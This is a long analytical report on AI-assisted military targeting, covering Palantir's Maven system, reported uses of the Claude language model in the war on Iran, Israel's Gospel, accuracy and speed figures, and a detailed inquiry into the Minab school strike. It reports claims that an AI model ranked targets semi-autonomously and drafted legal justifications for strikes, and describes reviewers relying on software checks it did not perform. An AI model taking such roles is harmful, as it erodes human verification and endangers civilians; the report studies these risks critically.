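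By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The Act allows an exception in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so it may not apply where the consequences for the person are most serious. The rule has not yet taken effect because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it will not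 require a second person to check a name on a target list.

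## Finding and ranking targets at machine speed

Lavender scored people, but much of what armed forces attack is equipment and buildings. American forces search for these with the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that gathers intelligence on one map, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. They relied on it in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

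Maven is a decision-support system, and Pentagon policy requires people to select the targets. Both its admirers and its critics quote figures for its speed, but most of these are counts of targets, staff or software output, and are little help in working out how long anyone spent judging a target.

### How a detection becomes a target

The process usually starts with computer-vision software searching satellite photographs and drone video for military objects. Developers train the software on millions of labelled pictures. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes yellow boxes around potential targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A yellow box means only that something looks like the objects people labelled as, say, missile launchers. It does not establish that the object is a launcher or that forces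 may lawfully attack it.

The categories developers give the software also affect what it can distinguish. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, gave an early example in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). The Pentagon had wanted software that could tell men, women and children apart, but Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found finer categories too difficult and settled for two, "people" and "vehicles". Experienced analysts watching the same kind of video could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson said the algorithms later improved.

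Maven then combines the detections with other information. In its demonstrations, Palantir mentions more than 150 data sources, including radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. The user sees a map covered in dots and, for each dot, the coordinates, the elevation, what is there and whether it is friendly. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), Maven also cross-references classified military databases and public material, which might include social media posts.

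Combining sources can expose a mistake or hide one. Radar emissions may show that a supposed fuel truck belongs to an air-defence battery. But if a ten-year-old database entry identifies a building as a barracks and yesterday's photograph shows it still standing, the dot on the map may look up to date even though the only evidence of military use is ten years old. To notice this, a reviewer would have to open the entry and check which source supports which claim.

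Next, a user moves the detection into a workflow where officers consider it as a possible target. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this step in a video that Palantir posted in March 2026. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes him as saying that people had previously moved detections by hand among eight or nine systems.

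The software also ranks targets. Commanders can ask for lists by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and sort them by strategic importance. The order affects which files staff open first and which they never reach. A high rank indicates how much a target would matter if analysts have identified it correctly. It is not evidence that they have, though an officer in a hurry could easily treat it as such.

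Finally, Maven pairs the target with a weapon. A tool called the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes a munition and the aircraft or other platform to deliver it. Maven also generates courses of action that include the direction of attack, and a commander can choose one with a click. In the Army's version, once a person approves the attack, the software sends the target data and firing orders straight to artillery units, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) explain in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. After the strike, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

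The old arrangement wasted time, and people make errors when they copy coordinates between systems. But it also meant that more people saw each target, and some of them may have noticed that something was wrong. Maven's founders also wanted to weaken the separation between intelligence staff and operations staff. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, fought to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI directly to operations.

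Whether a check disappears in practice depends on how a command sets up its workflow. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that users of such systems can run steps in strict sequence or in parallel. An investigator would therefore need to know how Maven was configured on the day of the strike, including which approvals the software required before a target could move forward.

### From drone video to a permanent programme

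Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, which was accumulating faster than analysts could watch it. Google, the first major partner, withdrew in 2018 after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work. Palantir took over and built the interface, while Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others supplied much of the AI. American forces tried early versions in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm there.

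The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first experimented with the Maven Smart System in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. That year the United States also used AI to look for Russian equipment on behalf of Ukraine. American officers gave the Ukrainians "points of interest", a term that let the officers avoid saying they had supplied targets. Manson describes one case in which Ukrainian forces hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans told them about it.

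In May 2024 the Pentagon awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

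On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war on Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a stable place in the defence budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, says the change was due by the end of September. Feinberg moved oversight from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to Stanley's office, and gave the Army responsibility for future contracts. He wrote that AI-enabled decision-making should be "the cornerstone of our strategy".

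*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) mentioned the deadline eight days before it expired but did not report that the Pentagon had completed the change. It quoted a senior official, James Mazol, as saying that users had risen from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. Manson reported more than 25,000 accounts as late as the end of March, so the two were probably counting differently. Neither number shows how many people review targets. Mazol's total includes users across all the commands, and he said the Pentagon was also extending the system to the National Guard Bureau.

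### What Claude was reported to do

Claude, made by Anthropic, is a large language model, a program that answers questions and drafts text. Klare dates its integration with Maven to late 2024. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Press reports agree that American forces used Claude against Iran, but differ on what it did.

Defense One describes the smallest role for Claude. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude is an add-on that helps coordinate Maven's other modules and makes them easier to operate, but does not directly recommend targets. Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. Other accounts describe a larger role. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification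 and simulating battle scenarios". Lyngaas's sources said tools like Claude sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

Several newsrooms reported that the military used Claude, so that much is fairly well supported, but they relied largely on anonymous sources, and some may have spoken to the same people. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), issued on 5 March, attributed the confirmation to two unnamed sources and noted that the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model. A month later, Manson said that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had acknowledged using various AI tools but had not named Maven. Her own reporting had identified the system as Maven, with Claude in it.

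The claim that Claude identified targets has less support, and the claim about legal drafting has even less, since Military Times does not name a source for it. If true, the legal drafting claim may be the most important, because a military lawyer would start with a document that already argues for the strike and might edit that argument instead of deciding whether the strike was lawful.

The modest and the ambitious accounts may also describe the same thing. Suppose an officer asks Claude for the most important missile batteries in a province, and Claude calls on other parts of Maven to find and sort them. An engineer could reasonably say that Claude was only an interface, but the officer still gets a ranked list of targets. The prompts, the outputs and a record of which module supplied each entry would show how much Claude contributed.

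### The Gospel

Israel's nearest equivalent for buildings and other physical targets is the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven as software that uses many kinds of intelligence to support targeting, though they note substantial differences among such systems. Less is publicly known about what the Gospel's users see.

The best-known figures on its output come from Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli army until January 2023. Later that year, he told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year. During the war of May 2021, he said, the new system produced 100 a day, and the army attacked about half of them. However, he was comparing ordinary years with 11 days of war, when the army would have looked harder for targets whatever technology it used.

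In November 2023 the army said it had attacked about 15,000 targets in Gaza in 35 days, or roughly 430 a day. That figure counts attacks, whereas Kochavi was counting new targets, and many of the 15,000 must have come from files that analysts had prepared before the war. The Washington Post reported that the army turned to the Gospel when days of heavy bombing had used up these targets, and that the software could quickly supply hundreds more. So the Gospel helped sustain the bombing, but the daily total does not show how many targets the software generated.

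The army has said it aims for a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a human researcher's identification. A match would be good evidence of accuracy if the researcher identified the target before seeing the recommendation. If he saw it first, agreement could equally mean that he accepted it without much thought.

### How accurate the detection is

Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cites. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Military Times does not give the analysts' rate in those conditions, which is presumably also lower than their overall 84%. It also does not specify the objects or the resolution of the images.

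The software's overall error rate was therefore 40%, two and a half times the analysts' 16%. But the share "correctly identified" doesn't show how often the software marks a harmless object as a military one, which is the error that matters most to civilians in the area. A system that misses four tanks in ten but never mistakes a bus for a tank is much less dangerous to them than one that finds every tank but also flags many buses, and the 60% figure could describe something close to either. The data are also at least two years old, and Palantir and its suppliers have had time to improve the models.

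Confidence scores are not a reliable guide to whether a targeting system is right. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental targeting program, separate from Maven, that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn more generally that image classifiers can be wrong with high confidence, and that militaries mostly lack tools to alert users when an output is likely to be wrong.

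A low detection rate can be acceptable in a tool that directs analysts to places worth examining, particularly since nobody could watch all the video. The rate also matters less for fixed sites. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Iran's bases and factories are easier to see, and analysts had many of them on file before the war. The bigger danger with a known building is that its use has changed since someone last checked, as happened with the school in Minab that an American missile hit on the first day of the war.

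### What the speed figures measure

Five claims appear repeatedly in discussions of Maven.

| Claim | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003 | Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, on the XVIII Airborne Corps | Staff |
| Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, relayed by Tom's Hardware | Software capacity |
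| One person did the work for some 2,000 targets in two weeks | Shyam Sankar of Palantir, in Democracy Now! | Planning labour |
| US forces struck over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours | Military Times, citing The Washington Post | Attacks |
| US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days | Cameron Stanley, in Harper | Attacks |

The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 is impressive, but it measures staff numbers, not the quality of their decisions. Many of the 2,000 presumably copied data, updated slides and telephoned other headquarters, and replacing that labour removes no human judgment. Others must have been checking targets. The ratio does not show how many of the staff the corps did without were doing each kind of work.

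The figure of 20 people also comes from an Army corps that plans artillery and missile fire, so it is not evidence that 20 people planned the air war on Iran. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the corps's task significantly simpler than planning an air campaign. They found no AI system that managed the whole process of assigning aircraft to targets, and they report that planners have recently drawn up the main target list largely in Excel and PowerPoint.

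Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that in 2003 it took 50 to 100 people six months to plan attacks on about 1,000 targets in Iraq, and that in the war on Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. His figure for 2003 is far below the 2,000 people in the other comparison, so the two figures cannot cover the same tasks.

If that one person worked 12 hours a day for 14 days without breaks, they had about five minutes for each of the 2,000 targets. Working 24 hours a day would have allowed about ten. By Sankar's numbers, and assuming a 40-hour week, the planners of 2003 spent between 50 and 100 hours of labour on each target.

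Five minutes might be enough to confirm that the software has matched a sensible bomb to a building, but not to read a target folder, compare it with recent images and consider who may be inside. Either other people did that work at another time, or nobody did. Sankar was promoting his company's product and talking about productivity, so his remark is poor evidence of how Central Command reviewed targets. Still, officials who repeat the claim should be able to say who did the rest of the review.

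### Why strikes per day are a poor measure of review

The rate of strikes doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target, partly because many people can work at once. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, could give each target 72 minutes.

The work may also have taken place much earlier, because planning staffs build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war. The standard American air-planning cycle takes about 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions, and staff fix the target list about 36 hours before those missions begin. Central Command probably settled most of its first day's targets before the strikes began. Manson also says that the first-day total does not have to be the result of AI.

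General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Admiral Brad Cooper, complicated this explanation when he said, as quoted by Lyngaas, that the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and that Cooper was using it against Iran. If Kurilla meant dynamic targets in the strict sense, the command would have had to review up to a thousand targets a day, each within hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the dynamic process can handle only a limited number of targets, because commanders hold back few aircraft for it. Kurilla may have been using "dynamically" loosely, or Central Command may have gone well beyond the doctrine.

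Preparing a target early also carries a risk, because evidence about a building can go out of date. For a deliberate target, an inquiry should ask how long the original review took and when somebody last checked the evidence. A daily strike total doesn't show either, but Maven's logs might.

### The argument over speed

Militaries want speed because some targets move. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American aircraft could reach them. An army that takes hours to process a detection will keep losing such targets, and missiles from the launchers it misses may kill people, including civilians. Commanders also want to hit an enemy faster than it can repair and reorganise. Kurilla says a shortage of analysed data limited the pace of operations in Afghanistan.

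Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, responded to the concern about human control in a video on 11 March 2026. He said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI tools cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. The Army officer Matthew Fecteau makes the case in more detail in *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (Global Security Review, 2026), writing that people still verify the intelligence (analysts), review the strikes (lawyers) and make the decisions (commanders).

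Faster software can also protect civilians. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how headquarters end up with different versions of the same spreadsheet. If one office moves a building to the no-strike list while another is still using last night's file, aircraft may still bomb the building. A single shared list would prevent that. If software does the clerical work in minutes, staff can also use the hours they save to examine targets.

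Their commanders decide whether they do, and the incentives mostly favour more strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect pressure to give each decision less time and fewer people, because leaders who see the software process information quickly may underestimate how long judgment takes. They also expect officers to check less for themselves if they believe the system has already cross-checked everything. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". Fecteau defends the process but warns that reviewers may increasingly confirm the model's logic when they should challenge it.

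An Israeli intelligence officer described something like this to +972 Magazine in November 2023. He said that staff worked through a checklist, had no time to study a target in depth, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. Anyone in such a unit who stops to investigate a doubtful building falls behind. Cooper's assurance could be true of this unit, because a human would still make every final decision.

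When software can always supply another target that looks lawful, it is also easy to keep striking because targets are available, with less thought about whether each is worth attacking. Defense One, drawing on Joshi, argues that a version of this happened in Iran, where American forces showed "operational excellence" without a clear account of how destroying the targets would achieve the war's aims.

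The average time for reviewing a target is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of targets. Forty reviewers on 12-hour shifts could spend half an hour on each of 960 targets a day, so critics who treat a high volume of strikes as proof that nobody deliberated go too far. If the software offered the same staff 9,600 targets a day, they would have three minutes for each. At Maven's claimed capacity of 1,000 recommendations an hour, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds. Kurilla said that more data had created a need for more people to review targets. The figures that officials have publicised for Epic Fury include the numbers of targets and Maven users, but not how many people reviewed those targets or for how long.

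## Verifying a target: the Minab school strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, was one of the first targets of Operation Epic Fury. American cruise missiles hit it on the morning of 28 February 2026, while children were in class. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. American targeting data still classed it as a Guard facility, although walls had separated it from the base for most of a decade.

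In Minab, planners had to establish whether a building was still in military use. Commercial satellite images that would have raised serious doubt about this had existed for years. The case lacked most of the hard problems of verification, such as inferring a man's role from his phone records or having to decide before a target drives away.

### The missiles and the dead

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump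 at first suggested Iran was to blame. In June he said, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

The fullest account of the targeting is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times ran in September as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies heavily on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. They said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

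Early death tolls were higher than later counts. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 civilians and Defense One gave 175. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, later counted 156 dead. Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* divides his figure into 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 female teachers, seven parents and a few others. Shalev also cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children, fifteen of them six years old. Iranian officials do not consistently use the lower total. In November the state broadcaster Press TV still gave 168, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026).

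In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in March that every figure came from the Iranian government, and asked what dozens of boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's breakdown suggests that the school taught both boys and girls. Her complaint about sources was reasonable at the time but is weaker now, because the research group Airwars has published the names and ages of the dead. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes months of work with open-source information. Some of that information presumably came from Iranian media, so the count may not be fully independent, but a list of names is much easier to check than a total. The best estimate is therefore slightly over 150 dead, about 120 of them children, though the US government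 has not confirmed any figure.

### How the school stayed on the target list

A New York Times analysis of satellite images, which Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) summarises, found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg reports that the separate walls and entrances appear to have been complete by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground.

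The rest of the sequence depends on unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. It is unclear how explicit the warning was. *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, refers in its headline to a note "saying one was a school", whereas the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications to the site. A remark about new walls would have been a good reason to look again, but if the analyst wrote that the building was a school, it should have been taken off any target list until someone had disproved that.

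Nobody corrected the main entry in the next six years, whatever the analyst wrote. In late February 2026 the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. It then went through the usual reviews, which by doctrine involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The officials did not say publicly which of these reviewers opened the file or what they saw in it.

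The same officials said that Maven did much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes, when it had taken staff hours in past conflicts. That work includes assessing how targets fit the operation's objectives, so the figure does not mean that people verified each building in minutes. A school listed in the database as a naval facility would pass that assessment, because it would appear to fit the objective of attacking the Guard's navy.

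A database entry describes a site as it was when somebody last checked it, and the risk from old entries grows with the number of targets. Suppose that one listed building in a thousand changes to civilian use each year and nobody rechecks the list for ten years. About 1% of the buildings would then be civilian. A force that attacks 20 of them has an 82% chance of hitting no civilian building, but one that attacks 1,000 should expect to hit about ten, and its chance of hitting none is below one in 10,000. These figures are invented, and analysts will have updated many real entries more recently. But a command that plans to strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, as Central Command did, cannot safely assume that a database is accurate enough because it has served well enough in small operations.

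### Competing explanations

In the first weeks, much of the public discussion was about Claude, the language model in Maven. Defense One traced one version of the story to a local news site that had quoted a Defense Department logistics programmer on the growing use of a "Claude-based system". Defense One considered this version a misunderstanding of Claude's role. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target. Bloomberg's later account of the inquiry is about the database and people's reliance on Maven, which would have been a problem with or without a language model.

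Former officials told the news site Semafor in March that humans were to blame because they had maintained the data that led to the strike. The New York Times similarly reported that, according to the Pentagon's preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence service, had supplied older intelligence that still showed the school as part of the base.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but added that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there was no indication that its software had failed. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts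 said the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from the way it is defined in the contract.

Palantir's denial may be correct and still leave much unexplained, because software can work as its makers intended while its users believe it performs a check that it does not. Palantir employs former senior officers, some of whom work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. The training material, the screens staff saw and their exchanges with the company would help show whether anyone encouraged the mistaken belief or tried to correct it.

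All of these sources have interests to protect. Military officials might prefer to share the blame with a contractor, while Palantir has a large contract to defend. But the sources agree that the database was wrong, and disagree only about who should have noticed the error.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission gave a different account, finding that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Planners who attack a building because it is a naval facility must confirm what the building is. If they attack it to kill a commander, they must also confirm that he is there and consider who is with him. Both accounts could be true, since a report of a commander's presence would seem more plausible at a place the database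 called a Guard facility. The public evidence does not settle how the two accounts are related.

Zand put more of the blame on Iran. She said the school served the children of the Guard's navy and described this as evidence that Iran used human shields. But children do not become lawful targets because of where their parents work, nor does a school become a military objective because it is next to one. The UN mission found no evidence of military use and called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object.

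The school itself appears to have been targeted, rather than hit by a missile meant for the base, so more accurate missiles would not have helped. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report, says the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This agrees with what officials told Bloomberg about how the site moved through the target list.

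### Which check would have stopped the strike?

Correcting the database in 2019 would very probably have been enough, because without its military classification the school would have had no obvious reason to be on a list of Guard facilities. The rush before the war cannot explain why nobody made the correction, since there was plenty of time. It is harder to say whose job it was. The analyst recorded the change, but may have had neither the authority to edit the main entry nor a way of knowing who had it. The legal duty to verify falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and in 2019 this attack was years away. The blame for that stage seems to lie mostly with the organisations that maintained the entry and kept the two systems separate, which fits what the former officials told Semafor.

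Staff had a second chance to catch the mistake when they nominated the site. An imagery specialist who compared the database entry with a recent photograph would probably have found it. The pitch and assembly rows might not have been decisive, because soldiers also play football and line up on parade grounds. Play markings, painted walls and a separate entrance are much harder to reconcile with a naval headquarters. But the specialist would have had to look for changes in how the site was used, not just confirm that a building still stood at the coordinates.

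Planners were short of time in February, but they may still have had enough to check each target against a recent image. At 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would have taken 250 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 21 people. Some sites would have needed longer, and Central Command's imagery analysts had other work. Still, the effort was small for an operation of this size, and checking what a target is was part of their job. Of all the possible checks, this one is the strongest candidate for being both sufficient and clearly the planners' duty. The order for an overwhelming first day made it easier to skip, but commanders could have struck fewer targets or waited.

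Reliance on Maven helps explain why people might have skipped the check the law required. Someone who believes software has already searched for stale intelligence has less reason to open an old file. But a Maven warning could not have been that check, because people must verify the target and nobody has shown that Maven was supposed to do this for them. The staff who counted on a warning could have asked whether the software produced one. Their supervisors had a stronger duty to ask, since they decided how the command would use Maven.

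A civilian-harm specialist might also have caught the error. These specialists start by mapping the civilians around a target, which gives them reason to consult sources other than the military database. Their reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and none was done for Minab. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had left the team out of the operation. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about this site.

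With more than 1,000 targets due in a day, the commander could not have studied every file himself, but he could have required each one to include the date when someone last confirmed the target's use. He could then have sent back any file with an old date. Such a rule takes almost no time per target, and the person who approves an attack has the authority to impose it. If Central Command had such a rule, the inquiry should be able to explain how the Minab file passed it.

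A crew firing a Tomahawk from hundreds of kilometres away does not see the building, so there was little left to check once the crew received the coordinates. There may have been one last opportunity to check after the first impact. A photograph caption in the Fox News article mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is right and both were American, the second might have been avoidable, because attackers must suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. It would also matter whether any American was watching the site between the strikes. But a caption is weak evidence, and the published accounts disagree even on the number of missiles, with two in Bloomberg's and at least three in the Tehran Times.

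### The checks that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They search for anything that would disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

This is a sensible use of software, which can compare the date of every entry with later images and, unlike an analyst on a night shift, doesn't get tired. But "some anomalies" is not a measure of performance. Commanders would need to know how many bad entries the new functions miss and how often they raise false alarms, since staff tend to dismiss warnings that are usually wrong. Testers could plant old, incorrect entries among real ones and count how many the software flags.

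The functions also work only with the data they receive. If the 2019 remarks were still in an unconnected system, Maven could not detect that they contradicted the main entry, though it might still detect a new wall in satellite images. And if staff at Central Command relied on Maven to flag stale data before it was designed to do so, they will be tempted to rely on it more now that it does. A target without a warning could look like one that somebody has verified, when Maven may just have no recent information about it.

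### The UN mission's legal conclusion

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, published its findings in September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had carried out the Minab strike and that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians and damaged civilian objects. UN inquiries commonly use this standard, which is well below the proof a criminal court needs to convict. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the 18-page report is not binding.

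The mission held that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Its main legal point was that this went beyond negligence, because the United States struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and was reckless about whether that would happen.

Under Additional Protocol I, indiscriminate attacks include those that are not directed at a specific military objective. The mission presumably reasoned that aiming precise missiles at a single building does not satisfy this rule when the attacker has not established that the building is military. An American defence lawyer would answer that the planners honestly believed they were attacking a naval facility, and that an honest mistake is not a war crime.

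Which argument is stronger depends largely on what the planners knew, and the public evidence on that is poor. The 2019 remarks show that one analyst had noticed changes, but there is no public evidence that anyone who approved the strike had read them. The people who approved it could also have been reckless if they saw that the intelligence was old and went ahead anyway. If the file displayed the date of the last review, the mission's case against them is fairly strong. If their screens presented a ten-year-old classification as current, the case is weaker, and more of the responsibility falls on those who set up the system and allowed it to be used that way.

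Shalev reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it had to reach its conclusion without American help. A White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, dismissed the findings, saying that the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes in the conflict. In the remarks Zee News quotes, she did not address what anyone did to verify the school. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same document, which makes it difficult to portray the mission as friendly to Tehran.

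Even if the mission is right about recklessness, a criminal case would be difficult. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction before the court could act on a complaint about Minab.

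### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's inquiry could answer many of these questions. Hegseth announced in March that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, though Central Command appointed the general. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had postponed a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

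Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried that account and a Pentagon official's reply that the investigation was continuing. There was no sign of a release by late November.

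A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee its final report on the strike within 30 days of completing it. The deadline would have little effect if the Pentagon could keep describing the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft bill is also meant to compel the report's release.

Iran's vice president for legal affairs, Majid Ansari, said in November that Iran had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and that some of the lawsuits were still being registered. Sputnik took this from Press TV, which is Iranian state media, so the only source is the Iranian government. Iran will probably struggle in the European cases, because courts there generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Those cases are therefore unlikely to produce the target file, Maven's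 logs or the 2019 note.

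## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

At Minab the planners misidentified the building. Even when planners identify a target correctly, a commander must decide whether the civilian harm he expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage. His staff give him a number for the civilian side of that comparison, the collateral damage estimate. In some wars, superiors have also told commanders in advance how many civilian deaths they may accept per strike.

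### What a collateral damage estimate contains

The most detailed public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which the Pentagon released under freedom-of-information law. US forces now use a later, classified edition, so some details may have changed. The 2015 edition requires staff to answer five questions before any attack. Have they positively identified the target? Are civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon's effects? Would a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

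Analysts work through up to five levels. They begin by drawing a hazard area around the target, wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American inventory. If it contains no civilian building or other protected object, they rate the risk "low" and stop. Otherwise they repeat the exercise for particular weapons, with restrictions that shrink the area. At the first three levels, the edge of the area is the distance at which someone standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Only at the fifth level do analysts estimate a number of casualties. For each affected building they calculate

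casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table of typical occupancy for places such as homes, schools and shops, by day, by night and during special events. The casualty factor is 1 for a building in the inner half of the hazard area and 0.25 for one that only the outer half reaches. In a hypothetical example, a house has 2,500 square feet of floor and a casualty factor of 1. If the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet at night and 0.8 by day, the estimate is five casualties at night and two by day. Analysts can then recommend attacking only by day.

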